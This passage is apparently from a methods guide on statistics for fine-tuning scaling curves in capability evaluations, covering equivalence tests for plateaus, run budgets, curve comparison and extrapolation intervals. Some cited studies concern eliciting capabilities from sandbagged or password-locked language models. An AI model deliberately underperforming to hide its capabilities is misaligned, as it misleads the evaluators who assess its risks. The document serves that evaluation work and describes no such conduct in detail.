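Here s is the run-to-run spread, and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the x values from their average. If each size is double the last, three sizes lie at distances of −1, 0 and 1, so Sxx is 2. It is 10 for five sizes and 28 for seven. Going from three sizes to seven therefore cuts the standard error by a factor of 3.7. Getting the same improvement with three sizes would take 14 times as many runs at each size.

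The two claims need different intervals:

- The curve still rises if the whole 95% interval for the slope (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) lies above zero.
- The curve is flat if the whole 90% interval (plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies between −δ and δ, where δ is a margin that the evaluator stated in advance.

The check for flatness is an equivalence test, a method from drug research for showing that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard version, which uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the slope is below δ and the other whether it is above −δ, each with a 5% risk of error. The true slope can't lie beyond both limits at once, so the risk of wrongly calling a curve flat stays at 5%. A curve passes both tests when the 90% confidence interval for its slope lies between −δ and δ.

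The next table applies both rules to four invented results, with a margin of one point per doubling.

| Estimated slope | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.4 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 0.7 | Flat |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Rising, but by less than the margin |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Rising by more than the margin |
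| 0.2 | 1.02 | −1.8 to 2.2 | −1.5 to 1.9 | Undecided |

Two of these curves have the same estimated slope, 0.2, but only the one with the small standard error counts as flat. The curve with a slope of 0.5 meets both definitions, because a real rise can be too small to matter. To rule out a plateau, an evaluator therefore has to show that the lower end of the interval exceeds the margin, not just that the curve rises. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this a minimum-effect test.

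Lakens also describes a one-sided version of the flatness test, which checks only the upper limit. It suits an evaluator who cares only whether more data would raise the score, and it needs about a quarter fewer runs. But a falling curve also passes, and a fall may be a sign of bad training settings.

The margin should depend on the decision at stake. If an outsider could plausibly collect 16 times as much data as the evaluator, or four more doublings, a slope of one point per doubling would add about four points, provided it stayed the same. If four points would not change the risk assessment, a margin of one point per doubling is reasonable. For psychologists who can't set a margin this way, Lakens suggests falling back on the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. This is a bad rule for safety evaluations because an evaluator with a small budget would get a wide margin and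 could call a steep curve flat.

### Why a non-significant slope does not show a plateau

Reporting a plateau requires the equivalence test, even when the interval for the slope includes zero. Lakens explains that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the slope were zero. The same data might be just as unsurprising if the slope were two points per doubling. He found that one psychology journal had published 108 articles containing the words "no effect", and that most of them relied on a non-significant result.

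Suppose the true slope over three sizes is 1.5 points per doubling, the run-to-run spread is 2.5 points, and the evaluator does three runs at each size. The slope will be non-significant 69% of the time. With one run at each size, that rises to 87%, even if the evaluator knows the spread from elsewhere. If evaluators treat a non-significant slope as a plateau, they will therefore find more plateaus when they do fewer runs. With an equivalence test, fewer runs make it harder to call a curve flat.

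*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines a real case of this kind, from an earlier study by Knopov that compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The study measured quality by AUROC, where 1 means the model separates familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly. The two methods differed by less than 0.006, which is inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the test did not establish that they were equivalent (p = 0.33).

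Knopov and Shvai calculated that, given the spread the study measured, its two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

An equivalence test can also mislead if the runs are not independent. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 paper on the limits of extended reasoning, tested equivalence within five points using the averages of three runs. According to its appendix, the runs differed only because the provider's servers did not give exactly repeatable results, so their tiny spread is weak evidence of how much independently sampled results would vary. The margin was also as large as the smallest effect the paper counted as a preference, so passing the test did not exclude such an effect.

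### What fine-tuning studies can afford

Several recent elicitation studies have no data-scaling curve to fit. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* uses one training size for each comparison. It reports that 29 worked solutions brought out much of the reasoning ability of a 32-billion-parameter model, while models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) sets aside a single pool of 400 multiple-choice questions for supervision and tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) plots its results against training steps instead of the number of distinct examples.

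Other studies do repeat their runs:

- *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) withheld text stating countries' capitals from 7-billion-parameter models, returned it at later points in training, and measured how much of it the models then needed.
- Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared fine-tuning with direct edits to the internal activations of eleven password-locked models.
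- *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) fitted scaling curves to decide how to divide a limited supply of labelled data between fine-tuning and a later correction step.

The table puts these beside three studies from earlier sections.

| Study | Training data | Repeats | Test and error shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 512 examples | 3 seeds per size | 745 to 3,088 problems, depending on the task; standard error |
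| Je and Raffel, 2025 | Seven sizes, 50 to 5,000 examples | 3 seeds, each with new examples | Up to 5,000 questions per task; seeds compared separately |
| *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, 2025 | Several sizes, the smallest being 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 examples | 10 draws of the data with 3 seeds each; a second check uses single runs | Fixed validation set; bootstrap interval |
| *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, 2026 | Growing shares of one dataset | 2 seeds, sharing the same rows | Standard deviation between seeds |
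| *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, 2026 | As much as the model needs to reach a target, from six starting points | 2 seeds | Country capitals; each seed reported separately |
| Le and colleagues, 2026 | About 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged answers for the activation edits | 3 seeds in several experiments, 1 in another | Held-out science questions; plus-or-minus figure over seeds |

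Two or three runs are typical, and they can be enough when the effect is large. At the last of the six starting points in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, one seed needed 1.8% as much data as a model trained from scratch, and the other 1.1%. The results differ by a factor of 1.6, but both show a saving of more than fiftyfold.

Three runs can also support a plateau if it spans enough doublings. Greenblatt and colleagues compared 4 examples with 512, a span of seven doublings. If the spread between runs had been 2.5 points, the standard error of that comparison would have been about 0.3 points per doubling, small enough to test a margin of one point. Evaluators have much weaker evidence of a plateau when they see a curve level off over its last two doublings.

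A paper can report many seeds without doing many training runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) used 30 seeds in one analysis, but only to set the starting points for fitting the curve. Each combination of model size and data size got one training run, always with seed 42.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 examples, with three independent runs at each size. The average scores are 42, 53, 59, 61, 62.0, 62.5 and 62.4%. The run-to-run spread is 2.5 points at every size, and the example leaves out error from the choice of test questions. The curve seems to level off at 256 examples. The evaluator had decided in advance to test for a plateau from that size upwards, with a margin of one point per doubling.

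Over all seven sizes, the slope is 3.0 points per doubling, with a standard error of 2.5/√(3 × 28), or 0.27. This average is precise, but most of the rise comes from the first two doublings, so it doesn't show whether the curve has flattened. Over the top three sizes, the slope is 0.2, with a standard error of 2.5/√(3 × 2), or 1.02. The 90% interval runs from −1.5 to 1.9, which is the undecided result in the table above. The data are compatible with both a flat curve and one that gains almost two points per doubling.

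This design could hardly have shown a plateau, whatever the scores. The 90% interval extends about 1.7 points on either side of the estimate, so it doesn't fit between −1 and 1 even if the measured slope is exactly zero. The interval would be short enough only if the estimate of the spread were unusually low, which would happen less than 4% of the time. Tests of correlations can have the same problem. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* reports simulations in which the two one-sided tests, with a margin of 0.1, never showed a correlation to be negligible in samples of up to 200.

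The number of runs needed at each size follows from the standard error:

r = s² × (z₁ + z₂)² / (Sxx × δ²)

For an 80% chance of detecting a rise, δ is the true slope and z₁ + z₂ is 1.96 + 0.84. For an 80% chance of supporting flatness when the true slope is zero, δ is the margin and z₁ + z₂ is 1.645 + 1.28. Over the top three sizes, detecting a rise of 1.5 points per doubling takes 11 runs per size, and supporting flatness within ±1 point per doubling takes 27.

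Even 27 runs may be too few, because that figure assumes that the true slope is exactly zero. If the true gain is half a point per doubling, the curve still counts as flat by the evaluator's definition, but showing this with 80% probability takes 78 runs per size. The closer the true slope is to the margin, the more precisely the evaluator has to measure it.

Adding larger training sets helps more than repeating the existing ones. Adding three runs each at 2,048 and 4,096 examples extends the possible plateau to five sizes and reduces the standard error of the slope to 2.5/√(3 × 10), or 0.46. Reaching that precision with the original three sizes would take 15 runs at each. The wider design has about a 91% chance of detecting a steady rise of 1.5 points per doubling, but only about a 41% chance of supporting flatness. Raising the latter to 80% would take six runs at each of the five sizes.

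The next table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger spreads.

| Spread (points) | Standard error, 16 to 1,024 (3 runs) | Standard error, 256 to 1,024 (3 runs) | Standard error, 256 to 4,096 (3 runs) | Runs per size to detect a slope of 1.5, 256 to 1,024 | Runs per size to support flatness, 256 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 2 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 11 | 27 |
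| 5 | 0.55 | 2.04 | 0.91 | 44 | 108 |

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the spread, so reducing the spread is worth trying before adding repeat runs. Alderete and colleagues reduced it to just under a third of its original value by lowering one adapter's learning rate. In this calculation, that reduction would cut the number of runs by a factor of more than nine.

These figures assume the spread is known. Estimating it from the same runs takes slightly more of them, for example three per size instead of the two in the first row. For comparisons between two averages, *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* shows how to calculate the number exactly. Knopov and Shvai found that their simpler formula, which allows for an estimated spread, was never more than one run away from the exact number in the designs they tabulated, but they don't trust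 it below five runs per method.

### What the extra runs cost

Whether it is better to repeat runs or to add larger dataset sizes depends on which resource the evaluator wants to save. The next table compares two ways of reaching an 80% chance of supporting flatness within ±1 point, counting the examples processed in one pass over the data.

| Spread (points) | 256 to 1,024: runs in total | 256 to 1,024: examples processed | 256 to 4,096: runs in total | 256 to 4,096: examples processed |
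|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 9,000 | 10 | 15,900 |
| 2.5 | 81 | 48,400 | 30 | 47,600 |
| 5 | 324 | 193,500 | 110 | 174,600 |

(With a spread of 1 point, the formula asks for a single run at each of the five sizes. The table allows two, because single runs give a poor estimate of the spread.)

If the number of passes over the data is fixed, training compute is proportional to the number of examples processed, and the designs need about the same amount at the two larger spreads. If every run gets the same number of updates, or if testing takes more compute than training, total compute depends more on the number of runs, and the wider design needs about a third as much. Testing can easily take up most of the compute. On the three tasks with long written answers, Greenblatt and colleagues used most of their compute to evaluate the fine-tuned models.

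The comparison changes again if experts have to write the demonstrations. The wider design needs at least 4,096 of them, four times as many as the narrower one. But if the evaluator has only the 1,024 examples the narrower design requires, all 27 runs at the largest size use the same training set, so averaging them reduces the effect of the seed but not the effect of the examples. Independent runs at that size would need more than 27,000 examples. With a small pool, the evaluator cannot reach the required precision through more computing time alone.

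The two designs also support different claims. A flat result between 256 and 4,096 examples is better evidence of what a well-supplied outsider could achieve, but the slope is an average over four doublings. A curve that stays flat up to 1,024 examples and then gains one point at each of the last two doublings would have a slope of 0.5 points per doubling over the whole range.

### Dividing the runs between sizes

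Using the same number of runs at every size is convenient but inefficient for estimating a slope. When the evaluator fits a line to three equally spaced sizes, the slope is half the difference between the averages at the two ends, so the middle size has no effect on it. In the example, 27 runs each at 256 and 1,024 examples therefore estimate the slope as precisely as 27 at each of the three sizes, with 54 runs instead of 81. A few runs at 512 are still worth doing, because without them a rise followed by an equal fall would look like a plateau.

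If the evaluator split all 21 runs between the smallest and largest sizes, 16 and 1,024 examples, the standard error of the average slope across the whole curve would fall from 0.27 to about 0.18. But the evaluator would need runs at sizes in between to tell whether the slope is steady, because a straight line and a curve that levels off can both pass through the same two points.

Runs at larger sizes also take more compute. With a fixed amount of training compute, the comparison of two sizes is most precise when the number of runs at each is proportional to its spread divided by the square root of the compute per run. A run on 1,024 examples takes four times as much compute as one on 256, so with equal spreads there should be twice as many runs at 256. In the example, this saves about a tenth of the training compute. If scores also vary more at small sizes, as they did for Je and Raffel,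 the small sizes should get an even larger share of the runs.

Researchers who study pretraining face the same problem on a larger scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains how to compute the number of runs at each scale from their relative costs. In its four-scale example, the cheapest scales get many runs, but most of the budget goes to a few expensive runs near the scale of interest. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) chooses each new run based on the uncertainty that remains after the previous fit. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) cites a finding by Choshen and colleagues that several small models sometimes give better estimates than one large model, because results vary between seeds. All of these papers aim to predict results at larger scales, so their allocations don't directly apply to detecting a plateau within the measured range.

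A two-stage plan suits most evaluations. The evaluator first does a few runs at every dataset size to measure the spread between runs, then calculates how many more are needed at the ends of the range in question. Knopov and Shvai warn that a small pilot can make this calculation very inaccurate. They estimated the spread from four runs and calculated that 12 runs per method were needed, but the 95% interval for the required number was 4 to 3,542.

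The pilot in the worked example is better, because pooling 21 runs over seven sizes leaves 14 degrees of freedom. Even so, a measured spread of 2.5 points is compatible with a true spread between 1.8 and 3.9, and the required number of runs, estimated at 27, could be anywhere from 15 to 67. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence bound on the variance, instead of the estimate, made undersized experiments much less common. With an 80% upper bound, the evaluator in the example would plan for 40 runs per size.

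### Choosing between fitted curves

Many researchers approach the question differently. They fit a straight line and a saturating curve to all the points and ask which describes the data better. A curve with more parameters always fits at least as well as a simpler one that it contains, so the comparison needs a penalty. A common choice is the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc):

AICc = n × ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

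Here n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of the squared errors, and k is the number of fitted quantities, including the size of the noise. We prefer the curve with the lower value.

On seven averaged points, the AICc penalty is 14 for a straight line (k = 3) and 28 for a three-parameter saturating curve (k = 4). The saturating curve is preferred only if 7 × ln(RSS of the line / RSS of the curve) exceeds 14, which means it must cut the line's squared error by a factor of more than e², or about 7.4. For a four-parameter form such as the rectified law, the factor is almost 3,000. A straight line can therefore be selected because there are too few points for any other form to overcome its larger penalty.

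Even though the exponential example from the earlier table of curve families is almost flat after 512 examples, AICc may well choose a straight line for it when there are three runs per size and a spread of 2.5 points. The expected squared error of the averages is then about 59 around the best straight line and 8 around the exponential, a ratio of only 7.0.

Averaging the runs causes much of the difficulty, because it discards the evidence about how noisy each point is. If the evaluator fits the 21 individual runs instead, the saturating curve only has to cut the squared error by a factor of 1.16 to be preferred, and the expected factor in this example is about 2.3. But if the runs share training examples, treating them as 21 independent observations makes the evaluator too quick to prefer the saturating curve.

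More training sizes help as well. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) used AICc to choose between a straight line and a logistic curve for 1,270 plots of a metric against model capability, with one point per model. AICc chose the logistic curve for 386 of them. On a plot with fourteen models, the logistic curve would have needed to cut the squared error by a factor of only about 1.3 to be chosen. The paper also computes an interval for the ceiling of each saturating curve, and it calls the other curves rising only if the metric and capability have a rank correlation of at least 0.35.

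Both precautions make sense for fine-tuning curves. A saturating form can fit better because the curve bends at small dataset sizes, even if the score is still climbing at the largest. The power law with offset in the earlier table, for example, bends long before it reaches a plateau. A plateau should therefore be judged by the slope of the fitted curve over the range in question, together with the slope's uncertainty interval.

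The fitted parameters are a poor substitute for that slope. When *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* refitted its scaling law 30 times with different data and seeds, the parameters varied noticeably but the fitted curves stayed close together. Different combinations of ceiling and exponent can describe almost the same curve within the measured range.

A slope taken from a fitted curve usually has a narrower interval than one estimated from the top three sizes alone, because the small sizes help to determine the curve. The narrower interval is reliable only to the extent that the formula matches the true curve. An exponential that fits a sharp early rise has to level off soon afterwards, whatever the true curve does, so an evaluator who fits only exponentials has largely assumed the plateau they want to show.

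Bayesian methods express the remaining uncertainty as a probability. Knopov and Shvai mention one that defines a region of practical equivalence, much like the margin above, and calculates the probability that the true value lies inside it. In the worked example, if all slopes are equally plausible beforehand, the slope has a 66% probability of lying between −1 and 1 and a 10% probability of exceeding 1.5. These probabilities are more informative than "undecided", and a decision-maker can weigh them against the consequences of being wrong.

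But with so few runs, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the evaluator had expected a slope of about 3, give or take 1, the probability of a plateau would drop from 66% to 19%. Bayesian comparisons of whole curves are also sensitive to the prior, since a vague prior on the ceiling lowers the probability of the saturating curve. An evaluator who reports such probabilities should show them for several priors. The method also has no guaranteed error rate and, as Knopov and Shvai point out, no formula for the number of runs.

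Simulation takes more work but suits small experiments best, because it shows how often a method would go wrong with the actual design:

1. Fit the straight line and the saturating curve to the real runs, and record the ratio of their squared errors.
2. Use the fitted line to generate a thousand artificial experiments of the same size, with the measured spread as noise. Fit both forms to each and record the ratios.
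3. Do the same with the fitted saturating curve.
4. Compare the real ratio with both sets of simulated ratios.

If the real ratio is common in one set and rare in the other, the experiment can distinguish the two shapes. If it is common in both, the budget was too small, and applying another criterion to the same data will not fix that. The simulation can also include failed runs, shared training examples and unequal spreads, which AICc does not account for.

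### Choices made after seeing the data

These calculations assume that the evaluator fixed the range of the plateau before plotting the curve. An evaluator who plots the curve first and then looks for where it levels off, as is natural, can easily find such a point through noise alone. Suppose a curve truly rises by 1.5 points at every doubling from 16 to 1,024 examples, with three runs per size and a spread of 2.5 points. The chance that at least one of the six doublings shows no gain is 79% or more. If the last doubling shows no gain, the curve will appear to have reached a plateau.

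An evaluator can correct for this search by lowering the significance threshold, as Yan and colleagues did when they looked for rising errors in learning curves. If a plateau must include the largest of seven sizes and at least two others, it can start at any of five sizes. Dividing the 5% threshold by five gives 1%, so the flatness test uses a 98% interval instead of a 90% one. In the worked example, this raises the number of runs needed per size from 27 to 41.

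Choosing the starting point on one set of runs and testing it on new ones may take fewer runs. The original runs then can't count towards the test, but the evaluator can use the ordinary 90% interval and place all the new runs in the chosen range. A dozen runs in total is too few for either remedy, so the evaluator has to choose the range before training anything.

A margin chosen afterwards causes a similar problem, since any curve counts as flat if the margin is wide enough. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data would have satisfied for each comparison. It calls this an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence. If the bound is too wide to be a defensible margin, the paper treats the result as inconclusive. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops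 formal tests for margins chosen after the fact, using a measure of evidence called the e-value instead of the p-value.

The evaluator in the worked example could report an exclusion bound without further runs. The data rule out a slope of more than about 1.9 points per doubling between 256 and 1,024 examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* also gives the smallest effect that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the worked example, that is 2.9 points per doubling, so the experiment would often have missed a substantial rise.

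## Predicting scores beyond the largest training set

An evaluator who stops at 1,024 examples may need to know what an outsider with 65,536 could achieve. Extra runs at the tested sizes measure that part of the curve more precisely, but a forecast also depends on the formula used to extend it. A curve that passes a test of flatness may still improve at larger sizes, because the test covers only the sizes included in it. Under the rectified law of Lin and colleagues, a curve can be nearly flat at first and improve quickly later.

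### Two curves that agree up to 1,024 examples

Let k be the number of doublings above 16 examples, so that k is 6 at 1,024 examples and 12 at 65,536. Compare a straight line with a saturating curve:

S = 50 + 2k

S = 76 − 25.9 × 2^(−0.15k)

The saturating curve is a power law with offset, with an exponent of 0.15 and a ceiling of 76%.

| Examples | Straight line (%) | Saturating curve (%) | Difference (points) |
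|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 0.1 |
| 128 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,024 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 0.1 |
| 4,096 | 66.0 | 64.7 | −1.3 |
| 16,384 | 70.0 | 66.8 | −3.2 |
| 65,536 | 74.0 | 68.6 | −5.4 |

Up to 1,024 examples, the saturating curve and the line are never much more than one point apart. But if a plateau is defined as a gain of less than one point per doubling of the training set, the saturating curve reaches one at about 8,400 examples and the line never does.

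To detect the bend in the saturating curve, the evaluator has to show that its scores depart from the best straight line through them. Over the seven sizes from 16 to 1,024, the true scores depart from that line by at most 0.54 points, and the squares of the departures add up to 0.90. With a run-to-run spread of 2.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting the bend takes

r = 2.5² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.90 ≈ 55

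runs at each size, or 385 in total. Five runs at each of the seven sizes and five more at 65,536 would give about the same chance with only 40 runs, because a line fitted to the smaller sizes overshoots there by 6 points. But an evaluator who has 65,536 examples hardly needs a forecast.

### A large study with a short test

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted curves to translation and summarisation results. They pretrained models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on English and German or on English and Chinese. They then fine-tuned these models by changing all the weights, by training LoRA adapters, and by prompt tuning, which trains a short sequence of artificial input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each setting they averaged three runs, each on a different random subset of the data.

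Their formula multiplies the effect of the number of examples, D, by that of another factor, X:

L = A / (X^α × D^β) + E

X is the model's size, the amount of pretraining data or the number of added weights. For any fixed X, the formula is an ordinary power law with an offset.

Zhang and colleagues chose the parameters by minimising the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few bad runs do not dominate the fit. The minimisation algorithm, L-BFGS, can get stuck in a poor solution depending on where it starts, so they ran it from a grid of starting guesses and kept the best result.

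| Task | β: all weights | β: LoRA | β: prompt tuning | E: all weights | E: LoRA | E: prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.15 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| English–Chinese | 0.14 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Summarisation | 0.087 | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |

Doubling the examples removes about 10% of the removable loss when β is 0.15, and less than 2% when β is 0.025. Zhang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning benefits more from extra data. But they used 100,000 to 25 million examples for full fine-tuning and 8,000 to 100,000 for the two smaller methods. If the smaller sizes were partly in the slow early phase that Lin and colleagues found, that could explain some of the difference in exponents.

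The fitted floors, E, seem even less likely to be properties of the task. Under the fitted curves for summarisation, loss with unlimited data would fall to 0.98 after full fine-tuning and to practically zero after prompt tuning. Prompt tuning trains only a few input vectors, so it seems very unlikely to eventually beat training the whole model by that much. The data probably contained too little information to determine the floor.

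Zhang and colleagues tested the formula by leaving the largest training size out of each fit. That size was only 1.11 to 1.25 times the largest one they kept, or at most a third of a doubling. The average errors on held-out points were between 0.002 and 0.026, but the loss changes little over such a small increase in data. With the fitted values for prompt tuning on summarisation, going from 90,000 to 100,000 examples lowers a 1-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.006, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly as good.

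The study extrapolated further in model size than in data, predicting results for the 16-billion-parameter models from those with 1 to 8 billion. It reports large mismatches, particularly for LoRA and prompt tuning on English–Chinese translation, and attributes them to the small number of model sizes and an unstable pretraining run for the largest English–Chinese model. Both explanations are plausible, but similar problems can also make an evaluator's forecast fail. The study provides good evidence that a power law describes fine-tuning loss over a wide range of data, but very weak evidence that it predicts the loss several doublings beyond that range.

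### Tests over longer distances

Lin and colleagues extrapolated much further, to between 8 and 512 times the data they used. They wanted to pick the best of 30 models for a large dataset after fine-tuning each on a small part of it. Their "Accept then Stop" method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune on the largest subset the budget allows, then on half of it, then on a quarter.
2. Fit a straight line to these three results, with loss and training size both on logarithmic axes.
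3. Halve the subset again. If the new loss lies within five standard deviations of the line (measured by how far the earlier points scatter around it), accept the point and refit.
4. Stop at the first point that lies further away, since it probably belongs to the slow early phase, and extend the line to the full dataset.

They scored the method mainly by the correlation, across models, between predicted and actual performance on the full dataset.

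| Full dataset ÷ data used | Instruction mixture | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| 64 | 61% | 86% | 92% |
| 512 | 46% | 62% | 91% |

A good correlation shows that the method ranks models well, but all the forecasts could still be far too high. Lin and colleagues publish the loss at every size, so the unreported errors can be calculated for individual models. For GPT-2 on the instruction mixture, the forecast at 8 times the data is about 1.83, close to the observed 1.79. At 512 times the data it is about 2.8, an error of a whole unit of loss, because all the points used in the fit lie in the slow phase. For a 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model on summarisation, also at 512 times the data, the forecast is 1.27 and the observed loss 1.25. The ratio of data sizes alone is therefore a poor guide to the likely error. The error also depends heavily on whether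 the curve has already settled into its final shape, and an evaluator with only small training sets may be unable to tell.

The straight line also predicted better than the rectified law that explains it. At 512 times the data, the line's average correlation was 66%, compared with 59% when Lin and colleagues fitted the full rectified law to all the points. The rectified law had fitted very well within the measured range, but its four parameters are probably too many to estimate from a handful of small training sets.

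In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) varied both pretraining and fine-tuning data for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For each of five datasets, he took 15 checkpoints from the model's pretraining and fine-tuned each on ten amounts of data, from 10 to 1,100 tokens, with one run per combination. He then fitted formulas to the points below various cut-offs and used them to predict the points above, so the extrapolation ratio varied between splits. On an invented encyclopedia, the best root-mean-square error was 0.126. This is somewhat optimistic because it is the lowest across many settings of a penalty on large parameters.

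Removing the floor from Barnett's formula left that error unchanged to five decimal places. The test therefore could not show whether the loss levels off above zero, which matters a great deal at larger sizes. Adding a parameter that shifts the amount of pretraining data made the error almost five times as large, even though the extended formula contains the simpler one as a special case.

The closest evidence for test scores comes from Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*. They trained a small six-layer network to classify film reviews, news items and encyclopedia entries. They fitted three formulas to accuracies at 1% to 10% of the data, then combined the formulas to predict accuracy at 55% to 100%, an extrapolation ratio of 5.5 to 10. The average error on the four tasks was between 1.0 and 2.1 points.

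Errors of that size would be small enough for many evaluations. But when Chang and colleagues fitted the same combination using up to half of the data, the errors rose to between 3.0 and 7.3 points. Forecasting should be easier with more data and a shorter extrapolation, so the low errors at 10% may be partly luck. Chang and colleagues also describe no pretraining, and a network that starts from random weights has no latent skills that a few examples could bring out.

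Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, bring hidden-size tests up to date, though for initial training instead of fine-tuning. Their formula keeps the loss between the floor E and the loss L₀ of a model that has learned nothing:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

The quantity h is the sum of three power-law terms, which account for too small a model, too little training and too few distinct examples. Unlike most older formulas, it separates distinct examples from repeated ones. Bryant and Liu held out the runs with the most compute or the most data, roughly a tenth of the total, and compared six formulas on nine datasets. Their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests.

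### How wide the interval should be

A forecast without an interval is of little use, and intervals widen quickly outside the measured range. The next table is for an evaluator who has three independent runs at each of the seven sizes from 16 to 1,024, a measured spread of 2.5 points, and average scores that lie exactly on one of the worked curves. The 95% intervals are for the true average score.

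| Examples | Straight line (%) | Saturating curve (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 62.0 ± 2.1 | 62.1 ± 2.6 |
| 2,048 | 64.0 ± 2.6 | 63.5 ± 4.1 |
| 4,096 | 66.0 ± 3.1 | 64.7 ± 6.0 |
| 65,536 | 74.0 ± 5.3 | 68.6 ± 15 |

(The intervals for the saturating curve rest on a linear approximation, which is crude when they are this wide.)

These intervals leave out the run-to-run spread, which an interval for the score of one new run (a prediction interval) must include. For the straight line at 65,536 examples, including it widens the interval from ± 5.3 to ± 7.4.

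The saturating curve has the wider interval because its ceiling and exponent can compensate for each other. Barnett's results illustrate this for loss, which has a floor instead of a ceiling. On the invented encyclopedia, his 95% intervals ran from 0.05 to 0.81 for the floor and from 0.096 to 0.151 for the exponent.

One curve pairs the low floor with the low exponent, and another pairs the high floor with the high exponent, with the remaining parameter adjusted within its own interval for each. For a fully pretrained model, the two curves stay within about 0.04 of each other from 10 to 1,100 tokens, but at 1.1 million tokens one predicts a loss of 0.85 and the other 1.10. An evaluator who varies one parameter at a time, or combines the separate intervals as if the parameters were unrelated, will get the wrong interval for the forecast.

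The bootstrap accounts for this correlation automatically. The evaluator draws runs at random from the real ones, with replacement, then refits the curve and records its forecast. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the forecasts form the interval. If the training subsets are nested, the evaluator should draw whole chains of subsets.

With three runs per size, a simple bootstrap makes the interval almost a fifth too narrow, because resampling three values reproduces, on average, only two-thirds of the variance of their mean. For small experiments, it is better to simulate new scores around the fitted curve, using the spread pooled over all sizes.

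Bootstrapping does not correct for fitting the wrong formula. If the true curve saturates and the evaluator fits a straight line, the bootstrap interval at 65,536 examples will typically run from about 69% to 80% and just miss the true score of 68.6%. Bryant and Liu found a more extreme case when they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Across 200 bootstrap refits, the standard pretraining formula's error on the runs that used the most compute stayed between 0.328 and 0.334 on a logarithmic scale, so the refits agreed closely even though their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4.

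Averaging over several formulas includes some of this uncertainty in the interval. The variance of the combined forecast is the average variance within the formulas plus the variance between their forecasts. If the line and the saturating curve get equal weight, the forecast at 65,536 examples is 71.3% with a standard error of about 6 points. Those weights are a judgement, and scores up to 1,024 examples give little basis for choosing better ones because the two curves are so similar over that range. Averaging also does not account for shapes outside the chosen set, such as a score that falls as examples are added.

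### How fitting choices change published results

The formula is one of many choices that affect a forecast. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) reviews 51 papers on scaling laws, most of them about training from scratch. Its main example is how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a model ten times as large should get about 5.5 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) concluded that it should get about ten times as much.

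Porian and colleagues later traced most of this disagreement to how the learning rate rises and falls during training, which weights count towards the model's size, and a few other settings. They reproduced both results by changing these settings. Besiroglu and colleagues tried to repeat one of Hoffmann's fits and could not recover the published law.

Readers often lack the information to check for such problems. Of the 51 papers, 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 share analysis code and 17 provide scores or trained models. Among the papers that state the number of data points, most used fewer than 50, and some used as few as four. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can extrapolate across. They propose a checklist for authors to report the formula, the training setup, how they collected the results and how they fitted the curve.

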